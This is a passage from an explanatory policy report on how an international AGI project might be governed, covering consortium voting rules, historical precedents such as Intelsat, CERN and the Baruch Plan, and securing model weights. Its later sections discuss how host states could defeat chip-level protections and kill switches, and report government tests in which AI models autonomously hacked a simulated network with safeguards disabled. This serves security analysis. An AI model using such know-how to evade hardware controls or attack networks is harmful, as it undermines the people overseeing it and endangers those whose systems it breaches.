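| How votes work | Who holds the 23 per cent | Does the 10 per cent vote? | US share of votes | Other founders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to equity | Countries | Yes | 52% | 8 |
| In proportion to equity | Half countries, half companies | Yes | 58.8% | 4 |
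| In proportion to equity | Countries | No | 57.8% | 5 |
| In proportion to equity | Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | 0 |
| Flat 52% for the US | Companies | Yes | 52% | 5 |
| Flat 52% for the US | Companies | No | 52% | 3 |

As a further safeguard, MacAskill's main text requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore need at least five partners however the votes were counted, and any four founders could block a decision. The Five Eyes countries alone would be one founder short. No coalition could act against the United States, because the others never have more than 48 per cent of the votes.

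The draft treaty omits the founders' rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. If votes follow equity and the 23 per cent is unsold or held by companies, the United States could by itself choose the contractor, release the weights, strip another country of good standing and even amend the treaty, including the list of major decisions. The omission may be an oversight in a document that MacAskill calls tentative, but allied negotiators would need to correct it.

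Intelsat avoided the problem by setting its voting threshold a fixed margin above the largest member's vote. If the AGI treaty set that margin at 12.5 percentage points of equity above the American stake, the United States would need support from seven of the eight other founders, or from a mix of countries with an equivalent combined stake, regardless of how many shares companies owned.

Even with the founders' rule, the list omits several important decisions. It does not include starting or stopping a training run, although the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. It also leaves out approving a large run outside the project and raising the 10²⁷ limit, so on a literal reading, the United States could use its simple majority to let an American company train a rival model. The draft is unclear about whether "deploying" a model covers use inside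 the project, where AI would do the research that drives an intelligence explosion.

### Why the United States might join

The United States leads in AI and could try to build AGI without partners. MacAskill argues that it would give up little control by joining a consortium and would get several things in return.

One is money, since he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Countries in good standing would get their 10 per cent free, so the other shareholders would have to cover it. If they paid in proportion to their stakes, the United States would contribute about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and later buyers $256 billion. The United States would save more than $400 billion compared with funding the run alone, but would still pay nearly two thirds of what it spends on defence in a year. The smaller founders might struggle to pay.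 If the founders split their 15 per cent equally, New Zealand would owe about $21 billion, some 8 per cent of its annual output, so they would probably divide it by size instead.

The project would also draw on foreign researchers, some of whom might refuse to help one country dominate the world. MacAskill thinks American researchers might also work more willingly for an international project than for their own government, and accept stricter security. The supply chain matters even more. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers cannot currently replace, and members could promise the project first claim on new chips and withhold chips from rivals.

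Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on it, or build a competitor as Europe did with Airbus. MacAskill recommends that they form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans did in the 1960s. He concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today, and expects them to become credible only if governments believe that an intelligence explosion is near. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. In that case the main argument for a consortium would have to be cost-sharing, but companies already raise enormous sums without government help.

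Allies would have reason to join because, if the United States built AGI alone, they would have little say over it and might lose much of their power.

### How far the comparison holds

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a strategic technology it could have built alone. It did so because American leaders wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by Washington would have been poor propaganda. Nothing the administration did in 2026 suggests a similar motive for sharing AGI.

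The US government was also in a stronger position in 1962. It controlled every American rocket, it had developed much of the technology, and no company was yet selling a satellite service, so Congress could create COMSAT from scratch. An AGI consortium would have to contract with companies that already have customers, shareholders and their own plans, and the United States would have to stop companies outside the consortium from training large models. The treaty would give the government a reason to do that but no new legal power until Congress passed a law.

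MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the stakes are much higher for AGI than for satellites. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth many times that. They argue that bigger gains make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a fortune. The argument is persuasive for allies who would otherwise get nothing. But for the United States, bigger gains also increase the reward for keeping everything, particularly if the project's lead could make it in effect a world government.

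Military use is a harder problem. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secrets, so Intelsat could remain largely commercial, though American export controls limited what technology it could obtain. Military and commercial uses of a general-purpose model would be harder to separate, because the system that designs medicines could also plan cyberattacks. Forethought suggests limiting full technical access to a few founders, or to the Five Eyes. But if deployment needs the consent of six founders, four allies could stop the Pentagon from using the project's best model. The United States would probably demand an exemption for defence, and a broad exemption would remove the other members' influence over the uses they have most reason to fear.

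The allies are stronger in one respect than they were in 1964. Europe then had no realistic way to build a rival satellite system, whereas American AI now depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. That should win the allies better terms, although MacAskill and Hadshar warn that more equal partners may also bargain for longer. However, Taiwan, which has the most leverage, would not be a founder. Cutting off machines or chips would also affect only future production, so the threat would weaken once the United States had enough chips to build AGI.

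The plan depends above all on whether the United States would keep its promises once it had AGI, and Intelsat's record is mixed. Washington honoured its promise to renegotiate, and accepted a cap on its votes and the end of COMSAT's management. Later it used domestic law to change the organisation. Via Satellite's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) complained that the law in effect let one country impose its will on the 145 others. That is too strong, because other rich countries had also lost interest in the old arrangement and the member governments approved privatisation in November 2000. Hecker's *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (2005) linked the change to growing competition. Still, the other members had to plan their future around an act of the US Congress.

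The United States kept its word to Intelsat under conditions that might not hold with AGI. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so the United States would have lost much of the network's value by leaving. AGI would be useful to its owner without anyone else's cooperation. The American lead was also shrinking when Intelsat's members renegotiated, which strengthened the Europeans' position. Like Intelsat's original terms, those in MacAskill's draft are interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But if AGI widens the American lead, the allies would negotiate the permanent terms from a weaker position than when they signed the interim ones.

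Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, after settling their debts. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, leaving open what a departing member could take. If the United States left after building AGI, it would have half the data centres on its soil, and probably the contractor and most of the researchers. The other founders would have the remaining data centres, which would give them bargaining power only if they could run the model without American help.

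## How would a CERN-style or worldwide project work?

MacAskill's consortium would give the most votes to the country that invests the most, whereas CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, gives every member state one vote regardless of how much it pays. Politicians who call for a "CERN for AI" often mean little more than a large shared laboratory. But CERN also has unusual rules, and several would not work in a project whose product is dangerous and very valuable.

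### CERN's rules

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a council of delegates from the member states sets policy. The council decides ordinary matters by a simple majority of the states voting. It needs two thirds of all member states to approve a major new programme, appoint a director-general or set the scale of contributions. Admitting a new state requires a unanimous vote, and an amendment to the convention takes effect only if every member accepts it.

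Each CERN member state's contribution depends on its national income, averaged over three years. The council can cap any one state's share and charge a poorer member less. Members choose which programmes to join, pay only for those, and generally vote only on those. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

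The staff rule would suit an AGI project well, since it would forbid researchers to take private orders from one member. The project could also keep contributions based on income, but they would be hard to combine with equal votes. If the nine founders in MacAskill's plan adopted CERN's rules, the United States, judging by the size of their economies, would pay about 60 per cent of the cost and have 11 per cent of the votes. Six other founders could approve a programme against its wishes. CERN's largest contributor, Germany, pays only about a fifth, and a CERN member that loses a vote can still read the results.

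An AGI project could publish safety tests and some scientific findings, but not its weights or its best training methods, because readers could use those to build the same system without the safeguards. A ban on military work would be easy to write, but compliance would be hard to check because the model is general-purpose.

CERN's convention also lets a member withhold information to protect its own security. This does little harm in particle physics, but an AGI body enforcing a limit on training would need members to disclose their largest data centres. It also could not let members opt out of the limit, as they can with CERN's programmes, because developers would move to the countries that opted out.

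CERN does not stop countries from building rival accelerators. Germany has built large ones in Hamburg, and the United States ran a competing machine near Chicago for decades. An AI laboratory on the same terms would be one more competitor, and companies could still reach AGI first.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a multinational laboratory that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium's member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a cap. *Taking control* (2023) also pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap, so that researchers could study how to control powerful systems without racing anyone.

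Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs. GPT-4's training run used twenty times that amount, and the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty is a thousand times higher. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, xAI's Colossus 2 could reach the cap in about 15 minutes, and 500 H100 chips could reach it in a month. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather the chips for a leading model. Far more organisations can now obtain 500 chips. The cap would also have to fall as training methods improved, so still more organisations would need to be monitored.

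Enforcement would begin with cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' computing jobs. Governments would order them to block runs above the cap and would check one another's compliance. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated.

The consortium would deliberately work slowly. Its researchers would first try to match the abilities of models at about GPT-4's level, using systems that people can interpret and whose limits they can prove. Only after succeeding would they attempt something more capable. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for such architectures. They also warn that if a method for getting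 the same ability out of a smaller opaque model leaked, it could make the largest existing models much stronger. The consortium would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

Unlike CERN, the consortium would work in secret. Its systems would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would each see only part of the project, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaks. After leaving, they could not do similar work elsewhere. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single closed laboratory could slow safety research, and suggest a looser alternative: a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

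Any country could join and share in the benefits, starting with medical and scientific advances from narrow AI systems. But wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so the proposal would have many countries join the ban on training large models and only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would thus give up the right to train large models in return for a promised share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide whether a system was safe enough to release, or what a country could do if its share of the benefits never arrived.

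They also set aside political feasibility, though they imagine that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It is a weak precedent for AGI because chemical companies could make substitutes, and no government expected a military advantage from keeping the old products.

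### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical test is the American attempt to put atomic energy under a worldwide monopoly. In March 1946, State Department advisers including Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb, and leave safer work to individual countries. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because an inspector could not easily tell whether a national uranium plant had a peaceful purpose. If the Authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation. A worldwide cap on the size of AI training runs would work the same way, since inspectors would only need to detect a large run, not determine its purpose.

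Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman as a delegate, presented an amended plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

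At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Talks deadlocked in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The failure shows how hard it is to agree on who gives up an advantage first. It does not prove that a worldwide monopoly is impossible, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected any terms. Hausenloy and colleagues would start with a ban in the United States, which is closer to Gromyko's proposed sequence than to Baruch's. That should make their plan easier for China to accept but much harder for Washington.

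A monopoly on AGI would also start from a worse position than a monopoly on the bomb would have in 1946. Only one country had the bomb then, whereas companies in several countries now train capable models, and some release the weights publicly. A government that promised to hand over its models could also keep a copy on a few drives, which would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a uranium plant.

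### Belfield's package

Governments later settled for a more modest arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects national nuclear programmes without owning them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges most countries to accept its inspections. Belfield borrows from this system. His US-led allied project is the last of four parts in a package linked by access to advanced chips.

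The first part is the national regulation he recommends for private developers. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. The second part is an International AI Agency, which would grow out of the existing network of government safety institutes. It would check that countries' rules met common standards, and would also promote research and the sharing of benefits.

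The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's verdicts by barring countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Members would first set up a registry of chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where their owners said. Later generations of chips could have controls built in. For example, a chip could reveal its approximate location by how quickly it answered a signal, or stop working properly without a regularly renewed certificate. Chips could also require cryptographic approval from a group of governments before starting a large training run.

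The allied project would probably admit only countries that had joined the chip agreement. It would have first access to the newest chips, and perhaps eventually exclusive access, and would later pass them on to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries. These licensees could also receive the trained model. Belfield compares the project to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations, while the international agency watches for diversion.

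Each part would be weak alone. Without national rules, the agency would have nothing to certify, and without the agency, the chip agreement would have no common test of who should get chips. Without the chip agreement, a country that failed its inspection would lose little. The three parts could work without an allied project, but the project would have trouble without them, because companies outside it could continue large training runs or move them to a country with lax rules.

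The first part, domestic regulation, has weakened in the United States since Belfield wrote, because Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules. An international agency would have little federal regulation there to certify.

The package also depends on chips remaining scarce and essential. Belfield has good evidence that they are scarce, since many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59. But he accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken the whole scheme. Nuclear history also gives reason for caution about relying on scarcity. General Groves believed that a shortage of good uranium would help delay a Soviet bomb by as much as twenty years, but the Soviets had one in four years.

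### What Europe has funded

European leaders have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for much smaller projects. Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2024 while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. It became the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which centres on a €107 million series of grant calls, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE has no central site and links existing facilities across Europe so that scientists in fields such as biology and climate science can use large-scale AI. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) described it in June 2026 as still in its pilot phase. In October, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and others pledged models, computing time and other resources, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for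 science but demands ethical research* (2026).

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a more ambitious "CERN for AI". Its *RAISE the bar submission* describes an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, which is much closer to an AGI project than a scheme for giving scientists better tools would be.

Europe has also been paying for computing capacity and new laboratories. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing sites for training AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Such sites could host an AGI project but are not one themselves. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) reported that Germany launched a €125 million programme in May 2026 to help create advanced AI laboratories in Europe.

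The nearest thing to a joint European project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of that over five years. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million hours of processor time a year. The laboratory is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

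A hundred million processor-hours a year equals about 11,400 processors running constantly. If they were all H100s, the laboratory would have slightly more computing power than Oak Ridge's Lux and less than 1 per cent of what Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2. A training run using the whole year's allocation at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Newer chips would raise these figures, but hardly enough for the laboratory to compete with the largest companies.

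The founders want to pursue research that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities, and they hope to keep researchers in Europe. They do not seem to be trying to compete on size. The initiative is therefore best described as a frontier research laboratory that pools money and computing but does not restrict other developers.

In 2024 Belfield cited reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. He suggested this could become the core of an allied project without the United States. The new laboratory is starting with about 1% of that amount. Outside Europe, the Indian and Japanese programmes that Sitaraman and Parek studied do not aim at AGI either.

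### Restricting only the most dangerous abilities

An exclusive project would also stop outsiders from building advanced AI that could help people cope with the dangers. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill makes this objection to most existing proposals, including his own earlier ones. Differential development means influencing the order in which AI abilities arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

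The ability that worries him most is automated AI research, including chip design, because it could set off an intelligence explosion.

He would therefore give the international project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are intended to produce a system that could meaningfully automate AI research or create something potentially catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen. In one version, trusted companies could get permission for other large runs if they accepted oversight. In a looser and riskier version, they would need no permission, but building a prohibited system would be a crime.

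MacAskill thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies can afford such large runs. The project could test a model's abilities at intervals during training or place supervisors inside the company. Companies could still make large profits from permitted models, while those that cheated could lose the right to train models at all and their executives could go to prison. He compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though they can't list every form of fraud.

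Governments would also pay for helpful AI abilities through grants, prizes, purchase commitments, or work inside the project. MacAskill's examples include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, teaching, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. He would like AI to become superhuman in these fields, as it already is at chess, before more dangerous systems arrive. Some of these tools would be worth sharing even with a rival. The United States and its adversary would both gain if each had an AI good at finding mutually acceptable treaties. Companies and countries outside the project would also have less reason to resist it or race against it.

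Forethought acknowledges that MacAskill is uncertain whether any of this is technically feasible. He notes that the rules might miss a dangerous ability, and that outsiders might add a prohibited ability to a permitted model through further training, which could fall far below the compute threshold.

Recent progress has made both problems harder. Much AI research is writing and testing software, which is also one of the main things customers pay AI companies for. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI is already speeding up this research at Anthropic. A rule against systems that meaningfully automate AI research might therefore cover models already on sale, and companies would have a much stronger motive to resist it than MacAskill assumes. The fraud comparison is also limited, because courts usually judge fraud after the harm, while supervisors would have to recognise a forbidden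 ability before the company used it.

Selective restriction still has an advantage over a blanket cap, even if the boundary of what is restricted is unclear. Supervisors could focus on whether a company was using its models to speed up its own AI research, which leaves traces in computing records and staff practices. That would limit the most dangerous use without requiring developers to remove the underlying skill from every model.

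### Allied or worldwide membership

| Design | Votes | Limit on other developers | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's rules applied to AI | One per state | None | Member only if all existing members agree |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Not specified | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Possible joint sponsor with the United States |
| Belfield's package | The United States decides after consulting allies | National rules, and restricted access to chips | Outside the project, but able to buy chips if certified |
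| MacAskill's selective version, inside his consortium | In proportion to investment | No large runs aimed at automating AI research or other catastrophic abilities | Invited as a non-founding member |

Worldwide membership has two main attractions. AGI would affect everyone, so a body open to every country has a better claim to govern it than one limited to nine rich countries. A worldwide limit on AGI development would also be more effective, because a ban that China ignored would leave a capable developer free to continue.

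MacAskill nonetheless prefers a coalition of democracies. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that democratic governments are more likely to reflect on moral questions and to compromise. He also argues that a coalition should be safer than one democracy acting alone, since each member would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. He reasons that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. That argument works only if the other members can restrain the most powerful one, which his own plan would let them do on major decisions but not on ordinary ones.

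Worldwide decision-making could also be slow. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes partly weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Either prospect would make the United States less willing to join. The harm from a deadlock would depend on what happens when members can't agree. If a training run needed their approval, a veto would slow the project, which might be useful in an intelligence explosion. If the run continued until they voted to stop it, a single veto could keep a dangerous run going. A treaty could therefore require broad consent to start a run and let a small minority halt one, though a hostile member could use that power to obstruct the project.

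Secrecy is harder to maintain with worldwide membership. American security clearances can require citizenship and an absence of close ties to rival states, so existing rules would make it very hard for Chinese and American researchers to work together. Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. He suggests instead giving China evidence that the allied project is not a threat, including redacted risk assessments and test results, and possibly inspections.

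Hausenloy and colleagues propose a similar division, with the ban open to every country but access to the research restricted. A worldwide agreement on limits, with a smaller group building the AI, would avoid most of the problems of a shared laboratory. But unless China was in that smaller group, it would have to accept limits on its own AI while its rivals kept building theirs, much as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs.

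## Would a government project keep the technology more secure?

If AGI were stolen, a rival could get it without paying for the research, and a criminal could use it without the developer's safeguards. Advocates of government control often argue that only a state can prevent such theft. Whether they are right depends on what the project has to protect and from whom.

A model's weights are the most obvious target for theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts GPT-4's weights in the terabytes, which would fit on a few drives. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but running it cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief with the weights and some chips could therefore use a model almost at once, without paying to train it.

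Researchers' ideas are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who caught up on a year of such progress could train an equally good model with about a third of the compute. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. A thief would need chips and engineers to use them, but could keep using them in every later model.

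An enemy that cannot steal a model can still wreck the data centre or tamper with the training data. It can also bribe or threaten staff, or plant its own people among them, to help with any of this.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then defined a security level to match each class.

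| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top cyber powers' highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

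An AGI project would probably need security level 5, since several states would make it a top target. At that level, the model weights are kept on a completely isolated network, most of the hardware's communication functions are disabled, and inspectors check devices regularly. Added noise and delays hide the faint signals that running chips give off.

RAND concluded that companies would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach level 5. This supports a government role but not necessarily a government project, since agencies can also help private companies. Government involvement also doesn't guarantee security. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes US intelligence agencies, as well as Google and Microsoft. The judgements behind the upper levels are also less certain than those behind the lower ones, because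 the experts disagreed more about what the strongest states can do.

In the newest assessment, from July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting ideas and could probably begin work on level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated offices shielded against eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help with some of these measures. The study does not rate any company by name.

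Level 5 is still being defined. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a detailed standard for it, aims only for defences that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives a much more alarming account. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre builders. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special-forces soldiers to look for weaknesses.

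One report concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier American laboratory, and a former defence official interviewed for it gave the same assessment. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together made it possible to reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said that managers had left them unfixed for months.

Sabotage looked even easier. One former soldier estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of a $2 billion data centre, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The Harrises add that protecting against this attack would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. They also worry about Chinese-made transformers and the small controller chips that manage servers. One Taiwanese company supplies 70 per cent of these chips.

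Most of the striking claims rest on unnamed sources, and the Harrises blacked out many technical details to avoid helping attackers. Readers therefore can't check the OpenAI flaws, the cheap attack or the claim that every laboratory is compromised. Public cases show that the threat is real, though they don't establish that China has everything. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data on the company's servers.

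The Harrises recommend building new data centres far from cities, with as few Chinese parts as possible, and vetting staff faster and more thoroughly than ordinary security clearance does. One expert told them that even security level 4 would take 18 months to two years, and that level 5 would almost certainly require entirely new buildings. Because they think defences alone won't be enough, they also want the project to disrupt rival programmes, which could intensify the race.

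Most of the specialists the Harrises asked, including some officials, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. In their report, the Harrises propose that the Energy Department supervise the companies' technical work rather than run a laboratory itself. Public money would pay for the security that investors have little reason to fund. They think much of this is worth doing even without a national project.

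### One target or several

In a 2024 Forethought paper on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how a merger could improve security. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one company and closer access to government expertise.

A government project would be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. Every extra employee or building is another way in, so a project much larger than all the companies it replaced could be easier to penetrate. Hadshar and Davidson think the model weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger, and they cannot tell which effect would be larger. They expect merging the companies to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which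 has both the skill and the strongest motive.

Supporters of a merger can reply that several projects are only as safe as the weakest, since a thief has to succeed only once. Suppose five companies hold equally good models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 41 per cent. A merged project would then be safer even if heavier attacks tripled its risk to 30 per cent.

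This reply is weaker if one company is well ahead, because its security then matters far more than the others'. The government could also impose the same high standard on all five, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest. If that cut each company's risk to 2 per cent, the combined risk would fall to just under 10 per cent.

For sabotage, the calculation instead favours keeping the five companies separate. An enemy would have to stop all five to halt the work, and if each had an independent 10 per cent risk of being stopped, the chance of that would be 1 in 100,000. A merged project on one site could lose everything in one attack. Harris and Harris point out that sabotage can also lead to theft, because a project that loses its secure site must either stop or move to a less secure one.

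The Manhattan Project shows that strict secrecy can fail inside a single government programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Oppenheimer had won scientists at Los Alamos the freedom to discuss the whole project. An AGI project would also have to choose between open discussion and compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the main defence for ideas, but compartments slow research.

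### Dividing the weights among states

Consortium members need protection from one another as well as from outsiders. MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among nine founders could use the well-established method of splitting the decryption key.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key among several parties. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The project picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each state a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two states can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7. One state alone can't narrow down the key, because lines through its point cross the axis at every possible height.

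To require six states out of nine, the project would use a curve with six coefficients:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the other five coefficients are random. The first state receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any six values determine the curve and therefore k, while five leave every possible key equally likely. (In practice computers keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, which makes that last statement exact.)

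Any four states could then block the weights from being restored, and three could lose their shares without the project losing its model. A thief would have to steal shares from six governments. MacAskill's main text requires six founders to consent to major decisions, so the sharing scheme could help enforce that requirement.

However, this protects the weights only in storage. To answer a question or continue training, the machines must hold the weights in working memory in usable form. Once six states had restored the model, the country hosting the machines could try to copy the weights from memory and, if it succeeded, would no longer need the others' consent.

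The project could split the model across several countries so that no host had all of it. But the model would run slowly and would stop if one host withdrew, unless another site had a copy of that host's part. Intelligence specialists also told the Harrises that links between distant sites would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated optical fibre. That is a problem for any consortium that wants to train one model across several countries. It is also possible to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but this is still far too slow for a frontier model.

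### Secure chips and kill switches

Secure hardware offers partial protection. Some of Nvidia's AI chips can keep a model encrypted until it is inside the chip's package, and can send distant partners cryptographic evidence of which software is running. Governments could withhold their shares of the decryption key until they received that evidence.

These protections work best against remote intruders. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat recent Intel and AMD versions with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A host government would have far more money and as much time with the machines as it wanted.

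A kill switch lets partners stop the machines without entering the building. If the switch waits for a stop signal, the host can cut the connection. Bostrom's version avoids this by requiring regular signals for the machines to keep running, but an outsider who blocked those signals could halt the project. If any one of the nine governments could stop the machines, as in MacAskill's plan, a saboteur would need to penetrate only the least careful one.

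Neither kind of switch can recover weights that the host has already copied to ordinary chips. Harris and Harris judged in April 2025 that tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown were years away. No one has shown that such controls would withstand a determined state that holds the hardware. For now, partners could expect them to delay a seizure and perhaps reveal it, but not to prevent it.

### AI as an attacker

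RAND drew up its security levels when serious attacks required scarce human experts. AI is now making that expertise much easier to obtain. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes two OpenAI models breaking into a simulated company network without human help.

The AI Security Institute's test network, Zero Energy, had stronger defences than the institute's earlier networks. Its security design had been reviewed and the testers had not planted a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's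 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute.

The conditions favoured the models because they ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Even so, progress had been rapid since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute found that the model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

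Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with Sol to 39 per cent with Astra, but neither model solved any in the top class. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued and a secure data centre took two years to build, attackers' AI could handle tasks more than 30 times as long by the time the centre opened.

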